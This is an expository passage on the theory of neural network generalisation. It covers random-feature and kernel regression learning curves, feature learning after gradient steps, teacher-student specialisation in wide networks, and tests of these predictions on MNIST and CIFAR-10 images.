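The smaller of N and n limits how well a finite-width network performs. In *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024) derived the test error when N and n are any two powers of d. The network does as well as an infinitely wide one if n is much smaller than N, and as well as it would with unlimited data if N is much smaller than n. When the two are comparable, the test error peaks at n = N. With d = 100, a frozen network needs both well over 5,000 hidden units and well over 5,000 samples to learn a general quadratic function.

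Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2024), in *Random features and polynomial rules*, reached the same conclusions with the replica method, which also covers other convex losses. One of their simulations shows the whole sequence in a single learning curve. The network has d = 30 inputs, N = 10,000 hidden units and almost no ridge penalty, and the labels are the signs of a random polynomial that is half linear and half quadratic. The error drops when n is around 30, as the network learns the linear part, and again around 450, as it learns the quadratic part. It then climbs to the interpolation peak near n = 10,000. The theory matches the simulated errors closely over this whole range, although d = 30 is far from the infinite-dimensional limit.

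### Unequal variances change the count

This count gives an implausible answer for photographs. A 32 by 32 colour image has d = 3,072 pixel values and so about 4.7 million quadratic terms. The standard CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, or one for every 94 quadratic terms. If pixel values were isotropic, kernel methods could learn only linear functions from these images.

But a few directions account for most of the variation in images. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if the data lie close to a subspace with d₁ dimensions, the behavior of random features may depend on d₁ rather than d. With d₁ = 65, there are 2,145 quadratic and 47,905 cubic terms, so 50,000 images would be enough to learn every quadratic term and would reach the cubic step.

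Suppose 50 of the 3,072 input directions carry 90% of the variance in equal parts, and the others share the remaining 10% equally. The kernel eigenvalue of a linear term is proportional to its direction's share of the variance, and the eigenvalue of a product of two inputs is proportional to the product of their shares. A weak direction's share is 0.1/3,022, or 0.000033, while the product of two strong directions' shares is (0.9/50)², or 0.00032. Up to constants that depend on the activation function, the quadratic term therefore has the larger eigenvalue, so the student learns quadratic functions of the strong directions before linear functions of the weak ones. As with the strong input direction in the previous section, this helps only if the labels depend on the strong directions.

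A student therefore learns components in order of their eigenvalues, largest first, and polynomial degree matters only through its effect on the eigenvalues. For isotropic data, the eigenvalues fall into widely separated groups, so the learning curve has steps. If the eigenvalues decline smoothly, the learning curve also declines smoothly.

### Power-law learning curves

Suppose the eigenvalues are λᵢ = i^(−1−γ) and the variance of the teacher's output along direction i is i^(−1−c). In the notation used for the linear student, c = γ + δ. Without a ridge penalty, the definition of κ becomes

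n = Σᵢ 1/(1 + κ i^(1+γ)).

The terms are close to 1 until i reaches about κ^(−1/(1+γ)), and then they shrink. The sum is therefore proportional to κ^(−1/(1+γ)), which makes κ proportional to n^(−1−γ). The student learns a number of directions proportional to n, so the variance it misses in the remaining directions is again proportional to n^(−c).

It also misses a small fraction κ/λᵢ of each coefficient that it does learn. Even for the strongest direction, this adds an error of about κ², or n^(−2−2γ). The slower of the two rates determines the curve, so with noiseless labels

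E is proportional to n^(−min(c, 2+2γ)).

In *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) derived this exponent for Gaussian features, as well as the exponents for noisy labels. Label noise changes the curve because the fraction that reaches the predictions, D/n, does not shrink as n grows. Without a penalty, D/n tends to γ/(1 + γ), and noise of variance τ² adds an error of γτ² at every large sample size, so the learning curve flattens at this level.

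A ridge penalty lets the student stop after K directions. It then misses a variance of about K^(−c) and picks up a noise error of about τ²K/n. The two balance when K is proportional to (n/τ²)^(1/(1+c)), and the error becomes proportional to (τ²/n)^(c/(1+c)). (If c is larger than 2 + 2γ, then 2 + 2γ replaces it in the exponent.)

For example, when γ = 0.5 and c = 1, the noiseless exponent is 1, and working out the sums gives E ≈ 2.92/n. With 100 samples, the error is therefore below 2% of the teacher's total variance, which is 1.64. With noise, the best exponent is 1/2. The table shows errors from the κ formula, with τ² = 0.01 in the last two columns.

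| n | No noise, no ridge | Noise, no ridge | Noise, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.0029 | 0.0079 | 0.0066 |
| 10,000 | 0.00029 | 0.0053 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000029 | 0.0050 | 0.00016 |

At 100 samples, the best penalty is zero and the noise hardly matters. Increasing the sample size from 10,000 to 1,000,000 reduces the error by a factor of about 11 with the best penalty, compared with 100 for noiseless labels. According to Cui and colleagues, when c is at most 1, the crossover to the slower rate comes at a sample size of order τ^(−2/c). That is 100 here, and it would be 10,000 if the noise variance were 0.0001. An experiment with nearly clean labels may therefore never reach the slower rate, and extrapolating from its fast early improvement would underestimate the error at larger sample sizes.

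The crossover also explained why classical statistics had established the slower rate while newer studies of kernels reported faster ones. Cui and colleagues showed that both were right, because the classical work assumed noisy labels with a tuned penalty and the newer work used noiseless data. They added that power laws describe the eigenvalues and coefficients of some simple real data sets fairly well.

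### Formulas that need no fixed ratio to d

The power-law calculation does not involve d. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, proved a formula of this kind for networks of any width. It depends only on n, N, the ridge penalty, the eigenvalues and the teacher's coefficients, so it can be applied to a data set such as MNIST without deciding whether the number of samples counts as proportional to the dimension.

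Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, had already derived the formula by assuming that Gaussian variables could replace the features. Write fᵢ for the learned fraction λᵢ/(κ + λᵢ), p for Σfᵢ and, as before, D for Σfᵢ². The effective ridge κ now solves

(n − p)(1 − p/N)κ = nλ,

and the test error is

E = (B + τ²W)/(1 − W), with

B = Σᵢ λᵢβᵢ² (1 − fᵢ)[1 − fᵢ(N − p)/(N − D)],

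W = [D + (p − D)²/(N − D)]/n.

When N is infinite, W is D/n and these equations reduce to the linear student's. For the ReLU network with d = 100, n = 300 and N = 600, they give a bias factor of 0.17 and a variance factor of 1.32, the same values as Mei and Montanari's theorem gives.

The learned fractions add up to at most min(n, N). Simon and colleagues describe this limit as a fixed budget that is divided among the directions according to their eigenvalues.

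Defilippis and colleagues prove that, for typical eigenvalues, the relative error of the formula is of order n^(−1/2) + N^(−1/2), up to logarithms. A relative bound matters when the test error decays as a power law, because a fixed absolute error would eventually exceed it. The proof assumes that certain quadratic functions of the features stay close to their averages. They acknowledge that this assumption, which excludes many nonlinear features, is restrictive. They leave isotropic data on the sphere to future work, though they expect the formula to hold there too.

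In the power-law example, limiting the width raises the error. With 1,000 noiseless samples and no penalty, the error is 0.0086 for 2,000 hidden units, 0.0036 for 10,000, and 0.0029 for an infinitely wide network. With 1,000 hidden units and unlimited data, the error is 0.0057, about twice the error with 1,000 samples and unlimited width. In both cases, the error falls in proportion as the limited quantity grows.

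Width matters much less when labels are noisy, because a student that learns only K directions does not need as many as n units. Defilippis and colleagues' result implies that, to achieve the best exponent, N has to grow only like √n in the example, and like n^(1/(1+c)) for any c up to 1 + γ. With noiseless labels and the same range of c, N must grow as fast as n. For noisy labels and larger c, they improve on an upper bound on the required width that Alessandro Rudi and Lorenzo Rosasco published in 2017. With γ = 0.5 and c = 2.25, the required width falls from n^0.62 to n^0.54. At a million samples, that is a drop from about 4,900 units to 1,700 if constants are ignored.

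### When wider networks and near-perfect fits are best

Simon and colleagues used the formula to prove that, with a tuned ridge penalty, widening the network or adding data improves performance for any eigenvalues and any teacher. Nakkiran and co-workers had proved this for isotropic inputs and conjectured the general case.

The theorem follows quickly from the formula. Suppose a network gets more hidden units and its ridge penalty increases to keep κ the same. The fractions fᵢ, p and D then stay the same too. Since p is never smaller than D, the ratio (N − p)/(N − D) rises, which lowers B. W also falls. The wider network therefore beats the narrower one at this penalty, and does at least as well at its best penalty. With more samples, B stays the same and W falls. The theorem doesn't cover networks with a fixed penalty, which can still get worse as they approach the interpolation threshold.

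Their second result is that, for kernel regression on a large class of power-law tasks, the test error is near its minimum only if the training error is much smaller than the test error. Other theories of overfitting had mostly shown that fitting the training labels perfectly does little harm, whereas on these tasks a student that does not fit them closely has a substantially higher test error.

In the noiseless power-law model, the κ formula gives this result when c is greater than γ, so that the teacher's coefficients βᵢ shrink from the leading directions to the later ones. For infinite width, the ratio of training error to test error is (λ/κ)². With γ = 0.5 and c = 1, a student whose training error is a quarter of its test error has a test error 60% higher than that of a student that fits every label, and larger samples do not close this gap.

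Whether a near-perfect fit is best for a real task depends on the task's noise level and sample size as well as its exponents. Simon and colleagues point out that if the labels are pure noise, any fitting does harm. In the noisy example above, a perfect fit is best at 100 samples, but at 10,000 samples the best student's training error is about 60% of its test error, with both measured against noisy labels. Simon and colleagues find that standard image-recognition tasks, with the tangent kernels of convolutional networks, belong to the class where a near-perfect fit is necessary.

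## Theory of networks whose first layer is trained

The students discussed so far keep their first layer fixed at initialization. In the proportional regime, such a student learns only the linear part of its teacher, unless the inputs vary most along the directions that matter for the teacher's output. Taking one step of gradient descent on the first layer can allow the student to learn more than the linear part when the teacher depends on a single direction of the input. When the teacher is a wide network, no training method can achieve this until the number of samples grows like d².

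### What one gradient step finds

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, studied a network whose first layer is trained with one gradient step. The step uses n samples and leaves the output weights at their random starting values. Ridge regression then fits the output weights to n new samples. Because these samples are new, the features do not depend on the regression data, which greatly simplifies the analysis. The inputs are standard Gaussian. The output weights start at order 1/N, the scaling that allows feature learning, and this keeps the network's initial output close to zero.

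The step moves the weight vector wᵢ of hidden unit i along

aᵢ × (1/n) Σₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ)) σ′(wᵢ·xₖ) xₖ.

Here f(xₖ) is nearly zero, and σ′(wᵢ·x) has average μ1, the linear coefficient of the activation function. Putting in these two values leaves μ1aᵢ times the vector

v = (1/n) Σₖ yₖxₖ,

which is the same for every unit. The matrix of all the gradients is therefore close to rank one. The deviations of σ′ from its average also push each unit in a direction of its own, but these directions are nearly unrelated across units. Measured by how far a matrix can stretch a vector, the common part is larger by a factor of about √N.

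The vector v is the correlation between labels and inputs. For a single-index teacher f*(x) = h(u·x), where u has length 1, it is a noisy estimate of u. If L is the variance of the teacher's linear part and T the total variance of the labels, including noise, the angle between v and u satisfies

cos² = α/(α + T/L), with α = n/d.

For a linear teacher at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, T/L is 1.5, so 300 samples in 100 dimensions give an angle of 35 degrees between v and u, and 3,000 samples give 13 degrees. If h has no linear part, as with h(z) = z² − 1, v is perpendicular to u in the limit, so the step does not recover u.

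### Small steps and large steps

How the network can use this direction depends on the step size η, which is scaled so that each weight vector moves by about η/√N times its length. In a small step, η stays constant as the network grows, so each weight vector hardly moves, but the N movements share a direction, which is enough to improve the features. Ba and colleagues prove that the features can still be replaced by Gaussian variables, even after several such steps. After one small step, the student does better than an untrained one, but no better than the best linear function of the inputs. Its error is at least the variance of the teacher's nonlinear part, the same lower bound that applies to random features, tangent features and kernels based on inner products or distances.

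In a large step, η grows like √N and each weight vector moves by a distance comparable to its length. Ba and colleagues prove that, for certain single-index teachers, the error then drops below the floor even though the number of samples is only proportional to d.

Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, calculated the whole learning curve after a large step. (They write the step as proportional to d because they scale the gradient differently.) They replace the trained first layer with a random matrix plus a rank-one term, called a spike. If all output weights start out equal, the spike shifts every unit by the same amount, and unit i computes

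σ(wᵢ·x + rz),

where z is the component of x along v and r is the strength of the spike. The wᵢ are random vectors, slightly longer than before because of the individual pushes. Explicit formulas give r, this length and the angle between v and u. In one of their simulations, with tanh for both student and teacher, d = N = 2,000 and 5,000 samples for the step, the formulas give r = 1.10, a mean squared length of 1.10 and an angle of 33 degrees.

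This spiked random-feature model can be solved because the activation split still works once z is fixed. Each feature becomes

μ0(z) + μ1(z)(wᵢ·x) + μ*(z) × noise,

with coefficients that now depend on z. For instance, μ0(z) is the average of σ(G + rz) over a Gaussian variable G. This is a conditional Gaussian model like that of Wen and colleagues, except that the gradient step chooses the special direction. The student's output can contain the nonlinear functions μ0(z) and zμ1(z), but it remains linear in all other directions.

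Cui and colleagues derive the test error with the replica method, so their result is not proved. They also ignore any structure in the individual pushes. Even so, their curves closely match simulations of real networks trained with one gradient step at d = 2,000. One teacher is a sine function of u·x with variance 0.43, of which 0.065 is nonlinear. No kernel method can bring the error below 0.065 in this regime. The error stays well above that value when the first layer is untrained. Training the first layer brings it below 0.065, and using more samples in the gradient step lowers it further.

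Two functions of z cannot reproduce every teacher. With unlimited data for the gradient step, v equals u, and the error depends on how well μ0(z) and zμ1(z) can be combined to approximate h. If student and teacher both use erf, a spike of strength √3 makes μ0(z) equal to erf(z), and perfect learning is possible. For a sine teacher and erf units, the upper bound of Cui and colleagues is 0.008 at the best spike strength, about an eighth of the kernel floor. Starting with several different output weights helps further, because units with different weights receive different shifts, and each distinct weight adds two more functions of z. However, Yatin Dandi and co-workers proved in 2023 that one large step finds only one direction, even if the teacher depends on several.

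### One polynomial degree per threshold

Between small and large steps, the student gains nonlinear functions one degree at a time. Expanding σ(wᵢ·x + shift) in powers of the shift, which is about η/√N, gives a term of size (η/√N)^p at degree p. All N units share this term's dependence on x, so it counts about √N times as much as the unrelated parts of the features. It stands out when √N(η/√N)^p exceeds 1, or

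η > N^(1/2 − 1/(2p)).

The thresholds are N^(1/4) for the quadratic term and N^(1/3) for the cubic one, and they approach √N as the degree rises.

*A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that the feature matrix gains one spike at each threshold, and calculates the errors for the first two intervals. Up to the quadratic threshold, the student learns no nonlinear function. Between the quadratic and cubic thresholds, it learns part of the teacher's quadratic component. Within each interval, the limiting error does not depend on η. The improvement from learning the quadratic component contains the fourth power of the teacher's linear coefficient, so it is very small when the teacher's linear part is weak.

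They tested this with n = 1,000, N = 500, d = 300 and two teachers. One was linear with label noise of variance 1, and the other replaced the noise with a quadratic part of variance 1. The errors separated once η passed n^(1/4), because the network can learn the quadratic part but not the noise. The curves did not show sharp steps, which is unsurprising at this size because the quadratic and cubic thresholds, about 5.6 and 10, differ by less than a factor of two.

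### Teachers as wide as the input

A single-index teacher has only d unknown first-layer weights, and its linear part reveals the direction on which its nonlinear part depends. A teacher with k hidden units has kd such weights. If k is proportional to d (extensive width), this number grows like d², reaching 11,250 for d = 150 and k = 75.

In 2023 Hugo Cui, Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová calculated how well the best possible method could learn such a teacher from a number of samples proportional to d. This optimal learner knows the teacher's architecture, the distribution of its weights and the noise level, and it averages the predictions of all possible teachers, weighted by how well they explain the data. The calculation assumes Gaussian inputs and independent, random teacher weights. It also relied on a conjecture that certain outputs are jointly Gaussian, which Camilli and co-workers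 have since proved. According to Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, the problem reduces to linear regression in this regime. A well-tuned linear or kernel method is therefore optimal, and training the first layer cannot improve on it.

When n is proportional to d, there are enough samples to determine the teacher's linear part but too few to determine its quadratic part, as with a frozen first layer. Each of the k units contributes only a small share of the output, so no single direction stands out. For a ReLU teacher whose output weights average to zero, the linear part makes up 73% of the variance, the quadratic part 23% and everything else 3%. Even the optimal learner therefore has an error of at least 27% of the teacher's variance.

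This result is consistent with the success of one large gradient step, because the two apply to opposite kinds of teacher. The large step needs a teacher with one dominant direction. A real task may lie anywhere between these two extremes.

### From the quadratic part to individual units

When n is proportional to d², the number of samples is proportional to the number of teacher weights. Antoine Maillard and co-workers solved this case in 2024 for quadratic activation functions and Gaussian weights. If all output weights are equal, the labels depend on the teacher's first-layer weight matrix W* only through the product W*ᵀW*. Rotating the hidden units leaves this product unchanged, so with enough noiseless data the student can learn the teacher's function perfectly without identifying any of the teacher's units.

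For other activation functions, the higher-degree parts of the teacher do depend on the individual units. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, found two phases for the optimal learner. When n/d² is small, in what they call the universal phase, it learns the linear part exactly and the quadratic part gradually, while the higher-degree parts act as noise. No student unit resembles a particular teacher unit, and the error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or random signs.

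Above a critical value of n/d², student units line up with individual teacher units, which is called specialisation. This lowers the error because knowing the units makes every higher-degree part predictable at once. For odd activation functions such as tanh, which have no quadratic part, the error stays flat throughout the universal phase and drops suddenly at the transition. If the teacher's output weights differ in size, the student learns the units with the largest weights first because they affect the labels most, and there is one transition for each size of output weight.

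Barbier and colleagues derive these formulas heuristically, combining the replica method with integrals over large matrices, and do not expect them to be exact. For quadratic activation and Gaussian weights, applying the formula directly predicts specialisation, which rotational symmetry makes impossible. But the free entropy, from which the predictions follow, is off by less than 1%, and the predicted errors agree well with simulations at d = 150.

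A similar transition occurs in networks with many hidden units but far more inputs. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) used the replica method to study students that minimise a training loss with a ridge penalty, without knowing how the data were generated. Although these students are not optimal learners, they also specialise once the number of samples is proportional to the number of weights, which here is much smaller than d².

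### What training finds

A practical algorithm may not perform as well as the optimal learner, which sets the limit on what can be learned from the data. Barbier and colleagues ran several algorithms on data generated by their teacher networks. When the first-layer weights were random signs and the output weights were either all equal or random signs, a Monte Carlo sampler reached the specialised solution only if it started near the teacher. With Gaussian first-layer weights and equal output weights, a more advanced sampler started at random specialised for tanh units but stayed in the universal phase for ReLU units.

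For ReLU, Adam's error came close to the universal curve after Barbier and colleagues halved it to account for a single typical student having twice the error of the optimal average. When Adam or the sampler found the specialised solution, the training time grew exponentially with d. The results for Gaussian output weights were inconclusive. A fast algorithm that extends the method of Maillard and co-workers matches the universal curve at every sample size, but by construction it cannot specialise. Whether any fast algorithm does better on the hard teachers is an open question.

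Pérez Ortiz and colleagues also found a region where noisy gradient descent takes exponentially long to specialise unless it starts near the teacher. Outside such regions, ordinary gradient descent reached the same test errors as the noisy version, so their formulas describe a standard training method as well as a sampler.

Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) followed the training process itself in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*. Teacher and student both have k hidden units, with k proportional to d, and fixed, equal output weights. The labels are noiseless, and each step of gradient descent uses one new sample, so the number of steps equals the number of samples.

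The student learns the linear part of the teacher after about d/η steps and the quadratic part after about d²/η, where η is the learning rate. During this time the overlap between any student unit and any teacher unit stays near 1/√d, and the overlaps follow a Gaussian distribution. A few averages over all units are enough to predict the error. The error then plateaus at twice the variance of the teacher's higher-degree part, because the student does not learn this part and its own higher-degree part, which is unrelated to the teacher's, adds an error of the same size. For ReLU the plateau is at 0.023.

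The student leaves the plateau by specialising. Let ω be the largest overlap of a student unit with any teacher unit, and let r be the lowest degree above two in the activation function, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. On the plateau, ω grows at a rate proportional to

ηω^(r−1)/(kd).

The largest overlap starts near √(log k/k), the typical maximum of k small random overlaps. It grows most slowly at the beginning, so its starting value determines the waiting time, which is of order k^(1+r/2)/(log k)^((r−2)/2) at a fixed learning rate.

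This estimate leaves out the noise from using one sample at a time. The noise shrinks ω at a rate proportional to η²ω/(kd), so ω grows from the start only if η is below about ω^(r−2). The largest learning rate that allows this growth therefore falls as the network gets wider, and the number of steps becomes k^r/(log k)^(r−2). The table compares both estimates with the number of samples the optimal learner needs, leaving out constants.

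| Activation | r | Optimal learner | Fixed learning rate | Largest safe learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 3 | k² | k^2.5/(log k)^0.5 | k³/log k |
| ReLU | 4 | k² | k³/log k | k⁴/(log k)² |

One-pass gradient descent thus needs far more samples than the optimal learner. With a single teacher unit, it needs about d^(r−1) samples. With k teacher units, it needs about k times as many, because the student must pick out one unit from the combined output of all k.

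In simulations with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and k = d up to 560, the specialisation times followed the fixed-rate estimate for r from 3 to 6. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small effect of noise to what they call quadratic shielding. Once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts, gradient descent quickly corrects any random movement that would disrupt them, which removes much of the noise in the overlaps. By their estimate, shielding raises the safe learning rate for ReLU about 75-fold. It does not change how that rate depends on k, so networks much wider than those simulated should need smaller learning rates and follow the slower law.

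The derivation is heuristic and assumes shielding, though the measured movement of the overlaps supports that assumption. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the estimates depend on using each sample only once. Reusing samples can speed up learning in narrow networks, but its effect on specialisation in wide ones is unknown.

A student network can specialise and still not match its teacher perfectly. Apart from its linear term, ReLU's Hermite expansion has only even-degree terms, so a student unit can align with a teacher unit or point in the opposite direction. If the output weights are fixed, the reversed units leave an error that further training does not remove. Tanh units end up with the correct orientation.

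### Scaling laws for the optimal learner

Nguyen and Barbier obtain power-law learning curves like those in the previous section from a wide teacher whose output weights shrink like i^(−b), with b above 1/2. They consider activation functions without a quadratic part, such as tanh, and sample sizes much larger than d. The optimal learner can then recover teacher unit i only if

(n/d) × (output weight of unit i)² / (noise variance + test error)

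exceeds a threshold set by the activation function. As n grows, the units cross this threshold one by one, and the overlap with each unit jumps from zero to a positive value.

Let K be the number of units that the learner can recover. Each one has d weights to estimate and adds an error of order d/n. The other units leave an error equal to the sum of their squared output weights, which for these power laws is at most of the same order. The total is therefore

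E of order Kd/n.

The threshold condition makes K proportional to (n/d)^(1/(2b)), so the error falls as n^(1/(2b) − 1). Once the learner has recovered all k units, K stops growing and the error falls as 1/n. For b = 1, four times as much data halves the error before this point and quarters it afterwards. If constants are ignored, a network with b = 1, k = 100 and d = 200 reaches this point at about two million samples.

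The slower exponent equals that of a linear student with noisy labels and the best ridge penalty. The squared output weights replace the variance along each direction, and n/d replaces n because each unit takes d samples to learn instead of one. So a power law in measured errors is not enough to tell whether a network has learned features.

Nguyen and Barbier also trained students with Adam. With k = 100, d = 200 and 40,000 samples, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher. Students with about K units followed the predicted exponents, up to a small gap, and wider ones overfitted. This looks like the opposite of the result for frozen networks, where extra width never hurts at the best ridge penalty. However, the Adam training rescaled the students' weight vectors after every pass through the data, which does not replace a tuned penalty, so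 too little regularisation may partly explain the harm from extra width.

The theory is heuristic here as well. Its derivation leaves out one unit at a time and assumes that different units hardly interfere with one another. The Monte Carlo simulations that confirm it start with the recoverable units already at the teacher's values, so they test the predicted error of the optimal learner but not how hard it is to find those units from a random start.

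### Directions that gradient descent finds late

If the teacher depends on only a few directions, n proportional to d is enough in principle, but gradient descent may still miss some of them. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) studied networks with a fixed number of hidden units that reuse all their samples at every step. They distinguish easy directions, which gradient descent finds within a constant number of steps, from hard ones. In the single-index case, the direction is easy if some function of the label correlates with the input's component along it. The standard hard example is noiseless phase retrieval, where the label is (u·x)². Since u and −u give the same labels, no function of the label correlates with u·x. In the limit, the weights are still at right angles to u after any fixed number of steps.

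Training then depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If n/d is above a threshold, the Hessian develops a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector is partly aligned with u. The loss curves downwards along this eigenvector, so gradient descent amplifies any small component of the weights in that direction. Below the threshold, no eigenvector carries information about u.

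For phase retrieval with a single hidden unit, the predicted threshold for gradient descent from a random start is n/d ≈ 6.0, whereas the best known spectral method needs only 0.5. Simulations with d between 1,000 and 4,000 agree with the prediction. Starting gradient descent from the spectral method's estimate reduced the required number of samples about fivefold, so most of the gap comes from the random start. The threshold also depends on the activation function and the loss, so it reflects the training procedure as much as the task.

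The same mechanism explains a form of grokking, in which test error drops long after training error has fallen. In a run with d = 5,000 and n/d = 17.5, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Later the weights turned towards u, and the gap between the two losses closed. The delay grows as n/d approaches the threshold from above, because the gap between the negative eigenvalue and the others shrinks. Montanari and Wang prove their statements about the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. They rely on a heuristic argument, supported by simulations, to conclude that the Hessian determines the later course of training, over a number of steps that grows like log d.

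### Learning first, overfitting later

Training for longer can also undo what the first layer has learned. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) analyze a wide network with both layers trained on noisy labels from a single-index teacher. Their main example has 0.3 samples per weight, so the network can fit the noise completely. To make the equations solvable, they replace the error on each training sample, viewed as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Simulations suggest that this approximation describes real networks well.

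If the output weights start small, training has three stages. First, the network learns the teacher's direction in a time that does not depend on the width N, and training and test error fall together. Then, until a time of order N, the training error falls slowly while the test error stays roughly constant. After that, the training error goes to zero as the network fits the noise, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method with fixed features. Montanari and Urbani call this last stage feature unlearning. They also prove two simpler results about when overfitting can begin, which support this picture.

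A network ten times as wide, with the same number of samples per weight, therefore starts to overfit about ten times later, which leaves more time to stop training while the learned direction is intact. The effect of stopping time also complicates comparisons between trained networks and the frozen-layer theory. In this model, a network can beat every kernel method if training stops early, but does no better than a kernel if trained until it fits every label.

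## Tests on real data with the features held fixed

The formulas need a known teacher and a known covariance matrix, but real data sets come with neither. For ridge regression, Loureiro and colleagues therefore treat a large data set as if it were the whole population. They compute the covariance of the student's features over all the images in the data set, and the average product of each feature with the label. These averages, the label variance and the ridge penalty determine the predicted curve, whichever linear teacher is assumed to have produced the labels. They then train ridge students on random subsamples of n images and compare the errors with the prediction, without fitting anything to the measured curve.

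### Digits, clothes and generated images

In one experiment, four students classify MNIST digits as even or odd, with labels of +1 and −1. The first uses the 784 raw pixel values, and the second uses 1,953 random features. The third uses the scattering transform, a fixed cascade of image filters that also produces 1,953 features. The fourth uses the kernel that the random features approach at infinite width. Averaged over ten subsamples, the measured errors follow the predicted curves, including the location of the double-descent peak.

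The formula also works for trained features that stay fixed during the test. Loureiro and colleagues trained a three-layer network, with 2,352 units in each of its two hidden layers, to separate Fashion-MNIST images of clothes worn above the waist from images of clothes worn below it. They froze copies of the network after 0, 5, 50 and 200 passes through the data, removed the last layer, and fitted new output weights by ridge regression on subsamples of the images. The predictions agree closely with the measured errors at all four stages. After 200 passes, the rank of the feature covariance falls to 380, so the student has only 380 independent features and should reach its interpolation threshold at about 380 samples instead of 2,352. Because the network had already seen the label of every image, the experiment tests the formula but does not measure how well the features work on new clothes.

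A third experiment avoids this overlap by using a generative network, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, that turns 100 Gaussian numbers into a realistic colour image. Loureiro and colleagues could draw as many images as they wanted, and estimated the covariances from a million of them. They labelled the images with another network, which they had trained to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes of real photographs, so the teacher was known. The student's features came from a network trained on 30,000 generated images, and its output weights were fitted to newly generated images. The predictions were accurate even though the student used logistic instead of squared loss. Oddly, features from early in training did worse than the random features they had started from, and the predictions reproduced this too.

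In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020), Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan had already compared kernel regression with the κ formula in a similar way. They derived the formula with the replica method and computed the kernel's eigenvalues on the data set itself. With the tangent kernel of a two-layer network, separating 0s from 1s takes fewer samples than separating 8s from 9s, and the formula predicts both learning curves. The eigenvalues are nearly the same for the two tasks, so they cannot explain the difference.

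Canatar and colleagues use alignment to explain why one digit task is easier than the other. They measure alignment by cumulative power, the share of the labels' variance that lies in the first k directions. This share rises faster with k for the easier task. They show that if two noiseless teachers have the same inputs and one has more cumulative power at every k, that teacher also has the lower relative error at every sample size. The two digit tasks use different images, so comparing them this way is only a heuristic. With a Gaussian kernel, MNIST and CIFAR-10 also have similar eigenvalues but very different cumulative power. When Canatar and colleagues added label noise of variance 0.5, the predicted error peak appeared on both data sets.

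### Where the predictions fail

The agreement fails when error is measured as the share of misclassified images instead of as squared error. Loureiro and colleagues fitted the even-versus-odd MNIST student by ridge regression as before, then used only the sign of its output. The fitted weights were the same, but the predicted share of wrong signs was clearly wrong. Wen and colleagues found the same failure for a single-index teacher in the quadratic regime.

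The Gaussian theory also fails for logistic regression on real photographs, although it was right for generated images that imitate them. The task was to separate animals from other objects in grey-scale CIFAR-10 images, using the 1,024 pixel values as features. At 2,048 samples, the distribution of the student's outputs on real images differed from the prediction, especially in the tails. Many different sign teachers reproduce the real labels exactly, and Loureiro and colleagues leave open whether one of them would give a better prediction.

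Even ridge predictions fail when n approaches the size of the full data set. Loureiro and colleagues used a tangent kernel to separate 8s from 9s in a data set of 7,000 images. The predicted error went to zero as n approached 7,000, but the measured error levelled off. The formula treats the 7,000 images as the entire population, so the predicted error is zero for a kernel student that has fitted all of them.

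An extreme example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the labels are coin flips, and the kernel is so narrow that each image resembles only itself. A student trained on 3,500 of the 7,000 images memorises those labels and predicts zero for every other image, so its error on a new image is 1. The formula gives 0.5. This is the correct average over the data set, half of which the student has memorised, but it is the wrong answer for new images. In their MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments, Loureiro and colleagues also measured test error on the whole data set, training images included. The overlap matters little at small n. With 2,000 training images out of 60,000, it is about 3%. (The paper gives the size of these data sets as 70,000 in the main text and 60,000 in the appendix.)

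The kernel formula also assumes that the kernel's eigenfunctions behave like Gaussian variables. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, point out that real data never satisfy such assumptions, although the predictions work very well on images. To find out when the predictions fail, they solved a model with one-dimensional inputs x. The label is the sign of x, and the density of inputs near zero is proportional to |x|^χ, so for χ above zero few samples lie close to the class boundary. The student uses the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with the distance between two inputs.

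Without a ridge penalty, this student's error depends mainly on the two training points closest to zero, one on each side, because its prediction between them is roughly a straight line. The error falls like 1/n, whereas the formula predicts n^(−4/3) when χ = 1. The formula relies on averaging over many samples, but here the error depends mainly on two, however large n is. With a penalty well above n^(−3/2), enough samples influence the prediction near the boundary for the formula to be right again.

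Tomasini and colleagues extend the result to d dimensions with scaling arguments and simulations. They find that the formula gives the correct ridgeless exponent only as d grows without bound. High dimension may therefore partly explain why the formula works on images, and a ridge penalty makes it more reliable.

### Predicting the error from the training set alone

All the image predictions so far use the whole data set to calculate the error of a student trained on a small part of it. This limits their practical use, because someone with 60,000 labelled images would train on all of them, and someone with only 2,000 could not calculate the curve accurately. The comparisons are still real tests of the theory, because it has no parameters to adjust and it failed on real photographs with logistic loss. But they do not show that anyone could use the theory to predict an unknown error.

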